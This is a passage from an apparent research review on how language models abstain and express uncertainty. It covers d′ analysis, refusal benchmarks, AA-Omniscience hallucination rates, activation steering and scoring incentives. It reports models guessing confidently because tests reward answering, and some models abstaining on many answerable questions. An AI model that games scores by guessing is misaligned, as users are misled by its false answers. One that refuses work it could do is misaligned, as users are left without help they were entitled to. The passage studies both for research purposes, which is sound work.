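Examples from the same test can show how hard the test is, which probably explains much of the improvement in P(True). But examples that closely match the questions don't always help, and a close match isn't strictly necessary. Three TriviaQA examples did not help with other TriviaQA questions, while GPT-3 learned something about multiplication from examples of addition and subtraction. The benefit of the game record also carried over from popular misconceptions to trivia and maths, perhaps because most of the models were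 overconfident on all three.

The models whose confidence was least accurate at the start gained the most from the game. The record alone lowered the average calibration error of Llama from 0.534 to 0.474 and that of Gemma from 0.452 to 0.412, and it raised both models' AUROCs. For gpt-oss-20b and o3-mini, whose confidence was much better to begin with, it reduced the calibration error by only 0.01 to 0.02 and lowered the AUROC by about 0.03. General ability is a poor predictor of which models will benefit, since Claude Opus 4 did worse in the contract experiment than every Sonnet model. The strongest models in any of these studies date from 2025, so the results may not hold for the best models of late 2026.

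Developers who have many marked answers can usually improve a model's confidence estimates more by using them outside the prompt. Yang and colleagues used several thousand to fit a curve, by isotonic regression, that converts each stated confidence into the model's actual success rate at that level. On TriviaQA, this improved Olmo's score from 0.272 to 0.184, Qwen's from 0.246 to 0.166 and gpt-oss-20b's from 0.120 to 0.081 (lower is better), whereas three examples in the prompt had made all three worse. Zhang and colleagues got a similar result with Llama 2 7B on film reviews. Correcting its probabilities with a fitted curve and bins reduced the average calibration error from 0.099 to 0.010, while adjusting the temperature reduced it only to 0.077. In both cases a separate program corrects the model's confidence without changing the model itself.

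## Do examples add self-knowledge, or only make the model readier to say "I don't know"?

When a prompt contains examples that end in "I don't know", a model usually abstains more often, and its score on a test of self-knowledge may rise. There are three possible explanations. The examples may lead the model to express uncertainty that it already represents. They may instead lead it to abstain on weaker evidence that it doesn't know the answer, without making it better at telling which questions it will get wrong. Or the model may copy the wording of a refusal and apply it to questions that look like the ones refused in the examples.

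The three make different predictions:

| | Abstentions on knowledge gaps | Abstentions on questions the model can answer | Questions unlike the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression | Rise | Stay level or fall | The improvement carries over |
| Lower bar | Rise | Rise | Both kinds rise there too |
| Imitation | Rise if they resemble the refused examples | Rise if they resemble the refused examples | Little changes |

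More than one can be true at once.

### Separating sensitivity from readiness

Signal detection theory treats a decision as a comparison between evidence and a threshold. Here, the model has some evidence that it will get a question wrong, and it abstains if the evidence is strong enough. Let H be the share of knowledge gaps on which it abstains, and F the share of answerable questions on which it does. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

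d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The sensitivity d′ measures how well the model separates the two kinds of question, and is 0 when it doesn't separate them at all. The criterion c measures how strong the evidence must be before the model abstains. The formulas assume that the evidence follows bell curves of equal width for both kinds of question.

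Suppose a test has 100 knowledge gaps and 100 questions the model can answer. Prompt A doubles both correct and false abstentions, while prompt B doubles only the correct ones:

| | Correct abstentions | False abstentions | d′ | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 20 | 10 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Prompt A | 40 | 20 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Prompt B | 40 | 10 | 1.03 | 0.53 |

F1 rises by about 0.2 with either prompt, but only prompt B makes the model much better at recognising what it does not know. Prompt A improves d′ slightly. If it had only made the model readier to abstain, false abstentions would have risen to 24. A model that abstained on all 200 questions would have an F1 of 0.67, higher than with either prompt, even though it would not be distinguishing what it knows from what it does not.

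Real models differ in both respects. Dong and colleagues describe two small models with almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, on a test of when to use a software tool. One rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it on most questions, including many where it shouldn't have. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, reports d′ values from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Between two generations of DeepSeek models, d′ hardly changed (1.27 and 1.32), but c rose from 0.49 to 0.76, so the newer model needed more evidence before abstaining. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) suggests that prompts also change c more than d′ when models decide whether to refuse harmful requests.

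Sensitivity (d′) alone can't rule out imitation of the examples. If the unanswerable questions in a test look like the refused examples and the answerable ones don't, a model that copies the pattern will have a high d′. Checking for this requires reading the prompts.

### The prompts behind the SelfAware results

Yin and colleagues found that instructions and examples both raised models' F1 scores for detecting unanswerable questions. Their instruction gives "The answer is unknown." as an appropriate reply to an unanswerable question. They used six examples, and the three with unanswerable questions all end with "Thus, the answer is unknown."

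The scoring program compares replies with that phrase and others, so a model that copies it will almost certainly get credit, while one that expresses doubt in its own words may not. The 15% of uncertain replies that the program missed all came from bare questions, without the phrase in the prompt.

Suppose a model expresses doubt about 60 of 100 unanswerable questions and about none of the answerable ones. If the program misses 15% of these replies, it finds 51 and the F1 is 0.68. If the examples only make the model use the stock phrase, the program finds all 60 and the F1 rises to 0.75. This effect could explain some of the improvement Yin and colleagues reported, but not all of it. The comparison between the instruction and the examples is less affected, because both supply the phrase.

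The examples' topics are a bigger problem. The unanswerable examples are about the nearest alien civilisation, whether nuclear war will break out in 2050, and how many buses a school trip needs when the number of teachers isn't given. They closely resemble SelfAware's own questions about alien life, transport in 2050 and John's 24 dollars. They also match three of its five categories, and those three made up half of the unanswerable questions the researchers sorted. The answerable examples are about a skyscraper, two rock bands and a Norwegian cheese. A model could learn from this prompt to refuse vague word problems and questions about aliens or the future, and it would score well without using any self-knowledge.

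The bus question even has a sensible answer. There are 39 students and "several" teachers, and each bus seats 20, so any number of teachers from 2 to 21 requires three buses. None of the six examples is a question with an answer that the model lacks.

### Threats and examples in Abstain-QA

*Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues, 2024), a later study of models since replaced, provides the figures needed to separate sensitivity from readiness. The researchers built Abstain-QA, a set of 2,900 multiple-choice questions on general facts, exam subjects and Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India. They replaced the right option with a wrong one in half of the questions. Every question also had an option that read "I Don't Know/None of the above".

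The researchers tried increasingly strong instructions. In one, they warned the model that a wrong answer could have "extreme negative impacts" and told it to abstain at the slightest suspicion that it didn't know. In the most extreme version, they added, "If you make mistakes, I will be imprisoned and fined". They concluded that strict instructions and step-by-step reasoning improve abstention, and that larger models benefit more from examples.

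They reported how often each model abstained overall and how often it abstained on the unanswerable half, which is enough to work out the false abstentions, d′ and F1. The table covers 1,000 exam questions from MMLU:

| | Correct abstentions | False abstentions | d′ | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, plain prompt | 26.0% | 2.4% | 1.33 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, five examples | 34.2% | 4.2% | 1.32 | 0.49 |
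| GPT-4 Turbo, warning | 38.6% | 3.2% | 1.56 | 0.54 |
| Mistral 7B, plain prompt | 18.6% | 9.2% | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Mistral 7B, five examples | 18.6% | 13.0% | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B, warning | 71.4% | 57.0% | 0.39 | 0.63 |

Five examples made GPT-4 Turbo abstain more but left its sensitivity (d′) the same, as expected if the examples only lowered its threshold for abstaining. The warning may have raised its sensitivity a little, although the gain depends on a handful of false abstentions and could be chance. With the warning, Mistral's F1 more than doubled while its sensitivity fell slightly, and it abstained on more than half of the questions that had a right answer.

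Some of the false abstentions may have reflected real uncertainty about which listed option was right. So d′ here mainly measures how well the models detected that the right answer was missing, which is only part of self-knowledge.

### Does the accuracy of refusals change with their number?

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, tested models on answerable questions, so whether a refusal is appropriate depends on what the model knows. They measured how well refusals track this knowledge with the Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's chance of refusing a question and its chance of getting it wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if refusals are unrelated to errors.

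Calculating these chances directly would take many samples per question, so the researchers estimate the index from two passes. In the first, the model may refuse. In the second, it must answer the questions it refused, which reveals how many of those refusals avoided a mistake. The researchers assume that refusals and errors each depend on a hidden score that follows a bell curve, and find the correlation ρ between the two scores that best fits the counts. The index is then

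Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2).

For example, suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 questions and would get 50 of the 100 wrong if it had to answer them all. If it refused at random, about 25 of its refusals would be on questions it would get wrong. If 35 of them are, ρ is 0.59 and the Refusal Index is 0.57.

Pan and colleagues varied how often the models refused by writing four prompts with ten examples each, in which 0, 1, 4 or 6 of the examples had the reply "UNANSWERED". The table compares the prompts that produced the most and the fewest refusals on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Each figure is the change between them as a percentage of the model's average across all four prompts, so it can exceed 100%.

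| Model | Refusal rate | Right answers | F-score | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | +93% | −40% | −16% | +6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +43% | −84% | −60% | −7% |
| Qwen3-32B | +54% | −96% | −71% | +14% |
| Gemma 3 12B | +204% | −131% | −93% | +42% |

The refusal rate changed far more than the accuracy of the refusals. In a fifth model, also from the Qwen family, the Refusal Index fell by 19%. Pan and colleagues give an average change in the index of only 7%, but rises and falls partly cancel out in that figure. Ignoring direction, the average is 18%, compared with 98% for the refusal rate. Gemma is the exception, but its index is hard to trust because the reported overall value, 0.25, lies outside its own confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.19.

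Neither this study's F-score nor Yin and colleagues' F1 reliably shows whether refusals have become more accurate, because both can change when a model simply refuses more often. The F-score gives credit for right answers, so it falls with more refusals, while the F1 gives credit for refusing unanswerable questions, so it can rise.

More cautious prompts raised the share of the models' answers that were right, but the models answered many fewer questions.

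These results favour the view that examples only make models readier to say "I don't know", but the test has two weaknesses. The wording of the instruction changed along with the examples, so the effect of the examples alone is unknown. The labels also had nothing to do with what each model knew. An example asking when Baleka Mbete became deputy president of South Africa has the answer 2008 in one prompt and "UNANSWERED" in another. Such examples contain no information about what a model doesn't know, so it is unsurprising that they didn't help models recognise it. Examples that show refusals only on questions the model gets wrong might work better.

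Differences between models were larger than most differences between prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest Refusal Index, at 0.52, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.28 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.12. Accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation.

### When "unknown" is one of the options

Merely offering a way to abstain can have a large effect. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite logic problems to mark as true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it for 34.5% of the problems that had a definite answer, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points.

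Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points, so the word itself hardly mattered. One model's output described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Adding "Unknown" to ordinary questions with four options had little effect.

Ling and colleagues call this abstention inflation and argue that models are imitating the surface pattern of abstention. Their main evidence is that when they removed the extra option, the models correctly answered 66% of the problems they had abstained on, compared with 50% for guessing. But models would also score about 66% if they knew the answers to a third of these problems and guessed the rest. Without the option, their accuracy was about 79% on all the problems, which implies roughly 86% on those where they hadn't abstained. So they abstained mostly on problems they found harder.

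On the harder of the two problem sets, for example, GPT-5.4-nano abstained on 69% of the problems, a larger share than the 62% it had answered correctly when it could not abstain. The researchers treat this as the clearest case against genuine uncertainty. But abstaining was reasonable, because when the model had to answer the problems it had abstained on, it got only 52.5% right, no better than guessing.

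The models also chose "Unknown" for 85.1% of the problems that couldn't be settled. They wrongly chose it for 34.5% of those that could, which gives a d′ of 1.44 and a criterion of −0.32. The models could distinguish the two kinds of problem fairly well, but they leaned towards abstaining. They were poor at explaining why they abstained. When asked to choose between their own inability and a flaw in the problem, they chose the flaw at least 94.6% of the time.

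### The case for expression

The best argument that examples can bring out existing uncertainty comes from Lin and colleagues, whose 50 arithmetic examples improved GPT-3's calibration almost as much as fine-tuning did. They argue that 50 examples are too few to teach a model new features that would carry over to other tasks, so GPT-3 must already have had features related to its uncertainty, and the examples helped it use the right ones.

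The numbers support the first part of this argument. The examples came from 109 combinations of task and difficulty level, so 50 examples chosen at random would cover only about 40 combinations. The tests used different combinations, involving multiplication, division or questions with several right answers, so GPT-3 couldn't have looked up the success rate for a test question in the prompt.

The features GPT-3 used may not have been about itself. It could already recognise long numbers and different operations, and 50 examples are enough to show that long numbers go with low percentages. Lin and colleagues' argument makes it unlikely that GPT-3 learned entirely new features from the prompt, but it doesn't show whether the existing ones represented GPT-3's own uncertainty or just the difficulty of arithmetic. They also judged the prompts by calibration curves, which can improve even if the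 model gets no better at picking out its mistakes. They acknowledge that the format and content of the questions didn't change much between the examples and the tests.

A model can represent information without using it in its answers. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) used probes to test whether language models represented the truth of simple statements, including negated ones such as "Paris is not in Italy". The probes were almost perfect in every model, but several models that had only been pretrained did not use this information when asked whether the negated statements were true. Further training corrected their answers.

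Learning to use such information in one setting can also cause errors in another. After Laubrock fine-tuned a model on 2,000 news texts labelled as human or AI writing, it got better at judging newspaper and textbook passages. But it began to systematically misjudge chat messages, rating human messages as more like AI writing than the AI messages. These experiments changed the models' weights and did not test knowledge gaps, but they are a reason to test how well prompt examples work on unfamiliar subjects.

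### A control that would settle the matter

A better test would use questions that look alike, such as who founded various villages, and first establish which ones the model can answer. Every prompt would have the same instruction, the same example questions and the same number of refusals. Only the choice of which examples to refuse would differ:

| Examples that end in a refusal | What an increase in d′ over the instruction alone would suggest |
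|---|---|
| Questions the model gets wrong | Examples can help, but the reason is unclear |
| Questions chosen at random | The model already had the information and only needed a reminder to use it |
| Questions a different model gets wrong | Knowing which questions are hard in general is enough |

If the model improved only when the examples used questions it couldn't answer itself, and the improvement carried over to subjects absent from the examples, that would be good evidence that the examples had helped it use information about itself. If the improvement disappeared on new subjects, it would be more likely that the model was imitating the examples. If every prompt raised correct and false abstentions together and left d′ (how well the model separates questions it can answer from those it can't) unchanged, the examples would only have made it readier to say "I don't know".

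The number of refusals has to be equal because otherwise a difference in labels can hide a difference in caution. This happened when Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on other models' knowledge gaps, which outnumbered its own. The scoring should also accept any clear expression of doubt, so that a model gains nothing by copying a particular phrase.

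## Why does a model that registers a gap still answer?

A model may give a wrong answer because nothing inside it marks the answer as doubtful. Or it may have an internal signal that the answer is doubtful but give it anyway, because the signal is weak or because its training favours answering. Recent experiments help to separate these causes, although most used models that are no longer the best available.

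### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a factual test that deducts points for wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience*, where they argued that most benchmarks reward guessing over abstaining and so reinforce overconfidence in the later stages of training. The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026. Models answer each of its 3,000 questions once, without tools such as web search, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The subjects include law, health, business and software.

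Besides accuracy, the test has two main scores:

net score = percentage right − percentage wrong

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + declined)

A hallucination rate of 50% means that when a model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one half of the time, not that half of all its answers were false.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and net score (67). The table compares it with two earlier models that Artificial Analysis (2026) tested on an older, easier set of questions. The shares of wrong answers and Fable 5.2's hallucination rate are calculated from the published scores.

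| Model | Questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Current | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Older | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Older | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 63.6% |

Fable 5.2 did not correctly answer about 21 in every 100 questions, and gave a wrong answer to about 12 of those 21. Fable 5.1 declined only 6.6% of the older questions outright. It gave 1.8 percentage points more right answers than Fable 5 and 1.8 points more wrong ones, so the net score was unchanged.

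Other models guess much more or much less. On the older questions, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Astra's accuracy also rose by 4 points, so it didn't become more reliable only by declining more questions. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 was 7 points more accurate than Opus 4.8, but that its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%.

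Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon at medium effort and Argon at high effort, have the lowest hallucination rate on the current questions, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. It can hardly know more than Fable 5.2, and a model that declined every question would score 0%, so a low rate mostly reflects how often a model declines to answer.

Gemini 4 Carbon's caution probably reduces the number of questions it answers correctly. It can't have answered more than about 66% correctly, because its net score would then have been among the top three. It answered at most about 4% of all questions incorrectly, compared with 12% for Fable 5.2. Users who can't easily check answers might therefore prefer Gemini, while others might still prefer Fable 5.2.

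Scores on the test have risen quickly. When it launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0, giving about as many wrong answers as right ones. But we can't tell from these scores whether a model had any sign that its wrong answers were doubtful, because a misconception learned in training would also count as a hallucination.

### Does a model use its uncertainty?

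In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured models' confidence before giving them a way to abstain. They took 1,000 hard factual questions from SimpleQA and had another model write three wrong options for each. For example, the options for a question about who received an engineering award in 2010 were Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and "Golden Gate".

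GPT-4o had to reply with the number of an option. The researchers took the token probability of its choice as its confidence, after softening the probabilities with a temperature of 4.1 that they had fitted on 1,000 other questions. They then asked the same questions again with a fifth reply that meant abstaining:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must choose an option | 63.7% | 36.3% | – |
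| May abstain | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% |

The confidence from the first round helped to predict the abstentions in the second. Kumaran and colleagues describe the relationship with a threshold T and a softness τ:

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(T − confidence)/τ))

For GPT-4o, T, the confidence at which the model was equally likely to answer or abstain, was about 77%, and τ was about 20 percentage points. The formula gives a 79% chance of abstaining at 50% confidence and a 34% chance at 90% confidence.

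A soft threshold like this could explain why a model sometimes answers despite its doubts. At 50% confidence, GPT-4o would still answer about one question in five. It would also abstain on about a third of questions at 90% confidence.

The prompt encouraged caution. It warned that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, although every question had one, and added, "It's better to be safe than sorry." GPT-4o's 77% threshold therefore reflects this instruction, and the threshold might be much lower for an ordinary question.

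### Confidence or difficulty?

GPT-4o might have abstained on hard questions without using its confidence. To test this, the researchers asked it each question 20 more times at a temperature of 0.8, with the options in different orders, and used the share of right answers as a measure of difficulty. They also measured how closely Wikipedia articles matched each question, and summarised each question's meaning and wording in ten numbers.

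They compared the four predictors by pseudo-R², a measure of fit that is 0 when a predictor doesn't help:

| Predictor of abstention, used alone | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.106 |
| Difficulty | 0.019 |
| Meaning and wording of the question | 0.017 |
| Match with Wikipedia | 0.005 |

Confidence was the best predictor, with about ten times the effect of any other in a formula that combined them all. Difficulty added little once the formula included confidence.

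The controls are imperfect. The ten numbers for each question captured only 23% of the variation in the longer numerical descriptions they came from, and the Wikipedia search failed for 32% of the questions. But the measure of difficulty suits this purpose because it comes from GPT-4o's own results. It predicted abstention only weakly, which means that GPT-4o's abstentions followed its confidence on one attempt much more closely than how often it tended to be right.

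Even confidence left most of the variation unexplained, and the abstentions did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Assuming GPT-4o would have chosen the same options in both rounds, it abstained on 63% of the questions it would have got wrong and 53% of those it would have got right, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.26. The assumption is only roughly true, because its first choice remained the most likely of the four options on only 82% of the questions.

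GPT-4o's token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than its abstentions did, with an AUROC of 0.90. If the evidence for right and wrong answers follows bell curves of equal width, GPT-4o could have answered the same number of questions and got more than 90% of them right by choosing those with the highest probabilities. It got 69% right, only slightly more than the 64% it got without abstaining.

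This is good evidence that a model can have useful information about its mistakes and use it poorly. It doesn't show that a model has the same information when it writes its own answer, since a list of options provides extra clues.

### A second source of doubt

Kumaran and colleagues also showed each model its earlier answer and asked it to choose one of ten levels of confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In all four models (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model with 671 billion weights and a Qwen model with 80 billion), these stated levels were worse than token probabilities at identifying right answers. Yet adding the stated levels to the formula, alongside token probabilities, better predicted when a model would abstain. The two measures of confidence were only moderately correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4.

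So the decision to abstain seems to depend on more than how strongly a model favours one option. Gemma's activations provide further evidence. A probe on the activations just before Gemma replied could predict both kinds of confidence, but a probe on those at the end of the question, before the model had read the options, predicted almost nothing.

But Gemma's confidence predicted its mistakes poorly. Token probabilities identified right answers with an AUROC of 0.62, and a probe on its activations reached only 0.59. The researchers found no further information about correctness in the activations that helped to predict abstention. Gemma could therefore consistently use its confidence to decide whether to answer and still get many questions wrong.

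### Changing a model's confidence from inside

To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's activations directly, a method called activation steering. They chose 25 questions on which Gemma clearly preferred one option to abstaining and 25 on which it only slightly did. It had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups differed in confidence but not in accuracy. Subtracting the average activations of the second group from those of the first gave a direction, v, which they added at a single layer while Gemma processed new questions:

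new activations = old activations + α × v

A positive α was meant to raise confidence and a negative α to lower it. The table shows results on 500 questions, averaged over eleven layers in the middle of the model. The shares of right and wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Steering | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest reduction | 66.5% | 19.8% | 13.7% | 59.2% |
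| Strongest increase | 7.0% | 49.9% | 43.1% | 53.7% |

Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. A small change to its activations could make it answer almost every question. About half of the extra answers were right, so steering changed how readily Gemma answered much more than how well it chose which questions to answer.

The researchers estimated that 67% of the effect of steering came from shifting probability between the real options and abstention, or 71% after they controlled for difficulty. They attributed 26% to a change in how Gemma turned confidence into a decision. They conclude that steering mainly changed Gemma's confidence and left its rule for abstaining largely intact.

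This conclusion is less certain than the effect. To choose the 50 questions, the researchers compared Gemma's probability for its best option with its probability for abstaining, so the direction may represent a preference for answering as much as confidence in an answer. Their estimate has the same problem, because it counts a fall in the probability of the abstention reply as a change in confidence, even though that fall makes abstention less likely by definition. The experiment shows that something in Gemma's activations controls abstention, but not that it represents only how likely the answer is to be right.

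### Familiar names

A model might also answer because it recognises the subject of a question, even if it doesn't know the answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* describes earlier work that traced invented answers to mistakes in the circuits that recognise names. Ferrando and colleagues reported in 2025 that models have internal features for familiar entities, such as well-known people and places. In the same year, Anthropic described how recognising a familiar name can switch off a default "can't answer" pathway in one of its Claude models.

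Answering when a name is familiar usually works, because a model tends to have learned more about names that appear often in its training data. It fails when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. If the training data includes many articles that mention a scientist but none that list her papers, her name might switch off the model's default of declining to answer, and the model would then produce a plausible title.

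This account fits Jung and Gonen's finding that abstention on invented terms went along with abstention on rare real ones. But they looked only at replies, so their results can't confirm that this pathway was responsible.

### Doubts that come too late

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* looks for the parts of a model that decide between answering and abstaining. Before the model writes its first word, the researchers compare the highest logit among tokens that could begin an answer with the highest among those that could begin an admission of ignorance:

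Δ = logit of the best answering token − logit of the best abstaining token

If Δ is above 0, the answering token is more likely than the abstaining one. On one question with no known answer, Qwen 3.5 4B had a Δ of 3.25, so the answering token was about 26 times as likely (e^3.25 ≈ 26).

The study covers ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Some of its questions have no definite answer. Others come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, or with one of the necessary documents removed. The sign of Δ matched what the models then did 97.6% of the time.

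Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions, and separated them from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.81. But it was still above 0 for 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. So the models had some information that distinguished these questions, but it often wasn't enough to make them abstain.

To find out why, the researchers used the fact that each part of a model adds its output to a running total. Δ is therefore a sum of contributions from all the parts, apart from a constant:

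Δ = constant + v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ

The researchers gave every attention head and every MLP layer (another kind of processing unit) a dial that could turn its output down to zero. They trained the dials to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then applied pressure to open or close all of them. Dials on parts that don't matter move with the pressure. If a dial stays open despite pressure to close, the researchers count that part as promoting answers, and if it stays closed despite pressure to open, they count the part as promoting abstention.

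Between 2% and 12% of each model's parts passed one of these tests. The parts that promote answering tend to come in earlier layers than those that promote abstention. The researchers conclude that a preference for answering builds up first, and that the later correction is often too weak to reverse it.

Part of this conclusion is true by definition, because whenever a model answers an unanswerable question, the contributions towards answering must have outweighed those towards abstaining. The study adds the order in which these contributions appear and the finding that relatively few parts of the model are involved.

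A part labelled as promoting abstention may push against answering at the wrong times, because training closes a dial when the part behind it raises Δ more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. This could explain why making the answer-promoting parts ten times as strong almost eliminated needless abstentions, but making the abstention-promoting parts even 1,000 times as strong hardly reduced the answers to unanswerable questions. If those parts pushed against answering at the right times and were merely too weak, strengthening them should have helped.

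A small classifier trained on the activations of these parts was better than the model at deciding when to answer and when to abstain. It was correct 12.2 percentage points more often than the sign of Δ, and made 2.5 times fewer needless abstentions. It also worked on benchmarks it hadn't seen in training, and the gains also appeared in models with 27 to 35 billion weights.

The classifier was trained on labelled examples, so some of its advantage may come from learning what unanswerable questions look like. The study doesn't include questions that have an answer the model lacks, and recognising those is a separate ability.

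### When guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that training can also teach a model to answer even when the answer is probably wrong. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a chance p of being right scores p points on average, while abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero.

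Developers who choose between versions of a model by test scores will tend to favour the one that guesses. Ordinary reinforcement learning also creates an incentive to guess.

The remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs k points, the average score for answering is

p − k(1 − p),

which is above 0 only if p > k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the test can set k = t/(1 − t). The table shows what a model would score on average for answers with a 70% chance of being right:

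| Answer only above | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score at 70% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.20 |
| 90% | 9 | −2.00 |

With a threshold of 75%, the calculation is 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain.

The net score on AA-Omniscience takes away one point for a wrong answer, so a model trying to maximise it should answer whenever its chance of being right is above a threshold of 50%. The change from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 looks more reasonable in this light, because the extra right and wrong answers cancelled out, as they would if Fable 5.1 had begun to answer questions on which it had an even chance. For a user who would lose three points from every mistake, Fable 5.2's score of 67 on the current questions would fall to about 43 (79 − 3 × 12).

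No single penalty suits every use. A person trying to remember a film title may want the model's best guess, even if it is probably wrong, while a pharmacist checking a dose would want the model to abstain unless it was almost certain.

The way a company combines its scores can also create odd incentives. In its overall index, Artificial Analysis gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations, measured as 1 minus the hallucination rate. Take a model with roughly Fable 5.2's results on 100 questions:

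| Right | Wrong | Declined | Points in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 12 | 9 | 10 × 0.79 + 5 × (1 − 12/21) = 10.04 |
| 79 | 11 | 10 | 10 × 0.79 + 5 × (1 − 11/21) = 10.28 |
| 80 | 12 | 8 | 10 × 0.80 + 5 × (1 − 12/20) = 10.00 |

The score discourages guessing so strongly that a correct answer can lower it. Withholding one wrong answer raises the score, as it should. But correctly answering one of the declined questions lowers it slightly, because the 12 wrong answers then make up a larger share of the questions the model did not answer correctly.

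### What incentives can't explain

The incentive argument explains why training might favour guessing, but it doesn't prove that test scores caused any particular model to guess. Astra's large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, and the opposite change from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, suggest that guessing depends on how developers train a model as well as how capable it is. However, the developers could have changed many other things between those models.

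Penalties also do little for a model that is confident in its wrong answers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, GPT-5.6 Sol was right only 82.9% of the time, despite an average confidence of 98.5%. If it followed its stated confidence on a test with a 90% threshold, where each wrong answer loses 9 points, it would answer nearly every question and score about 0.829 − 9 × 0.171 = −0.71 per question. Better incentives would have to make its confidence more accurate as well as make it more willing to abstain.

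### Do models follow a stated threshold?

A user can try to set the threshold in the prompt. In the last part of their study, Kumaran and colleagues told models to silently estimate how likely they were to be right, and to answer only if the estimate was above T%. They varied T from 0 to 100 in steps of 10 and used the same 1,000 questions as before.

GPT-4o abstained more often as the stated threshold, T, rose, and the answers it gave became more accurate. The threshold and the model's earlier confidence had about equally large effects. Adding confidence to a formula that already included the threshold raised its pseudo-R² from 0.11 to 0.24.

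It didn't follow the rule exactly, however. A well-calibrated model with 80% confidence should answer until the threshold reaches 80%. GPT-4o was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%. The researchers' formula for this switching point is approximately

switching point = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both quantities in per cent. At 100% confidence, the switching point is still only 82%.

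The model also shifted gradually from answering to abstaining. At 80% confidence and a threshold of 60%, it should answer, but the formula gives it a 61% chance of abstaining. At the same confidence and a threshold of 90%, it should abstain, but the formula still gives it about a 20% chance of answering.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o behaved as if mistakes were worse than unnecessary abstentions. Another possible explanation is the prompt, which described abstaining as asking for advice from an "oracle" model that knows all the correct answers. A sensible person might ask for such help even with a good chance of being right. The confidence in the formula is also the researchers' own measure, which may differ from GPT-4o's internal estimate.

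Among the other models, a one-point rise in confidence offset a threshold rise of 1.80 points for GPT-4o, 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. A model that weighed confidence and threshold equally would have a value of 1, so DeepSeek came closest to the rule in this respect.

Gemma largely ignored the original instruction. It abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only about a third above that. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and tested them on Gemma with a threshold of 100%, at which it should never answer because its confidence can't exceed 100%. Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time with 13 of the paraphrases, and the researchers used the one that made it abstain every time.

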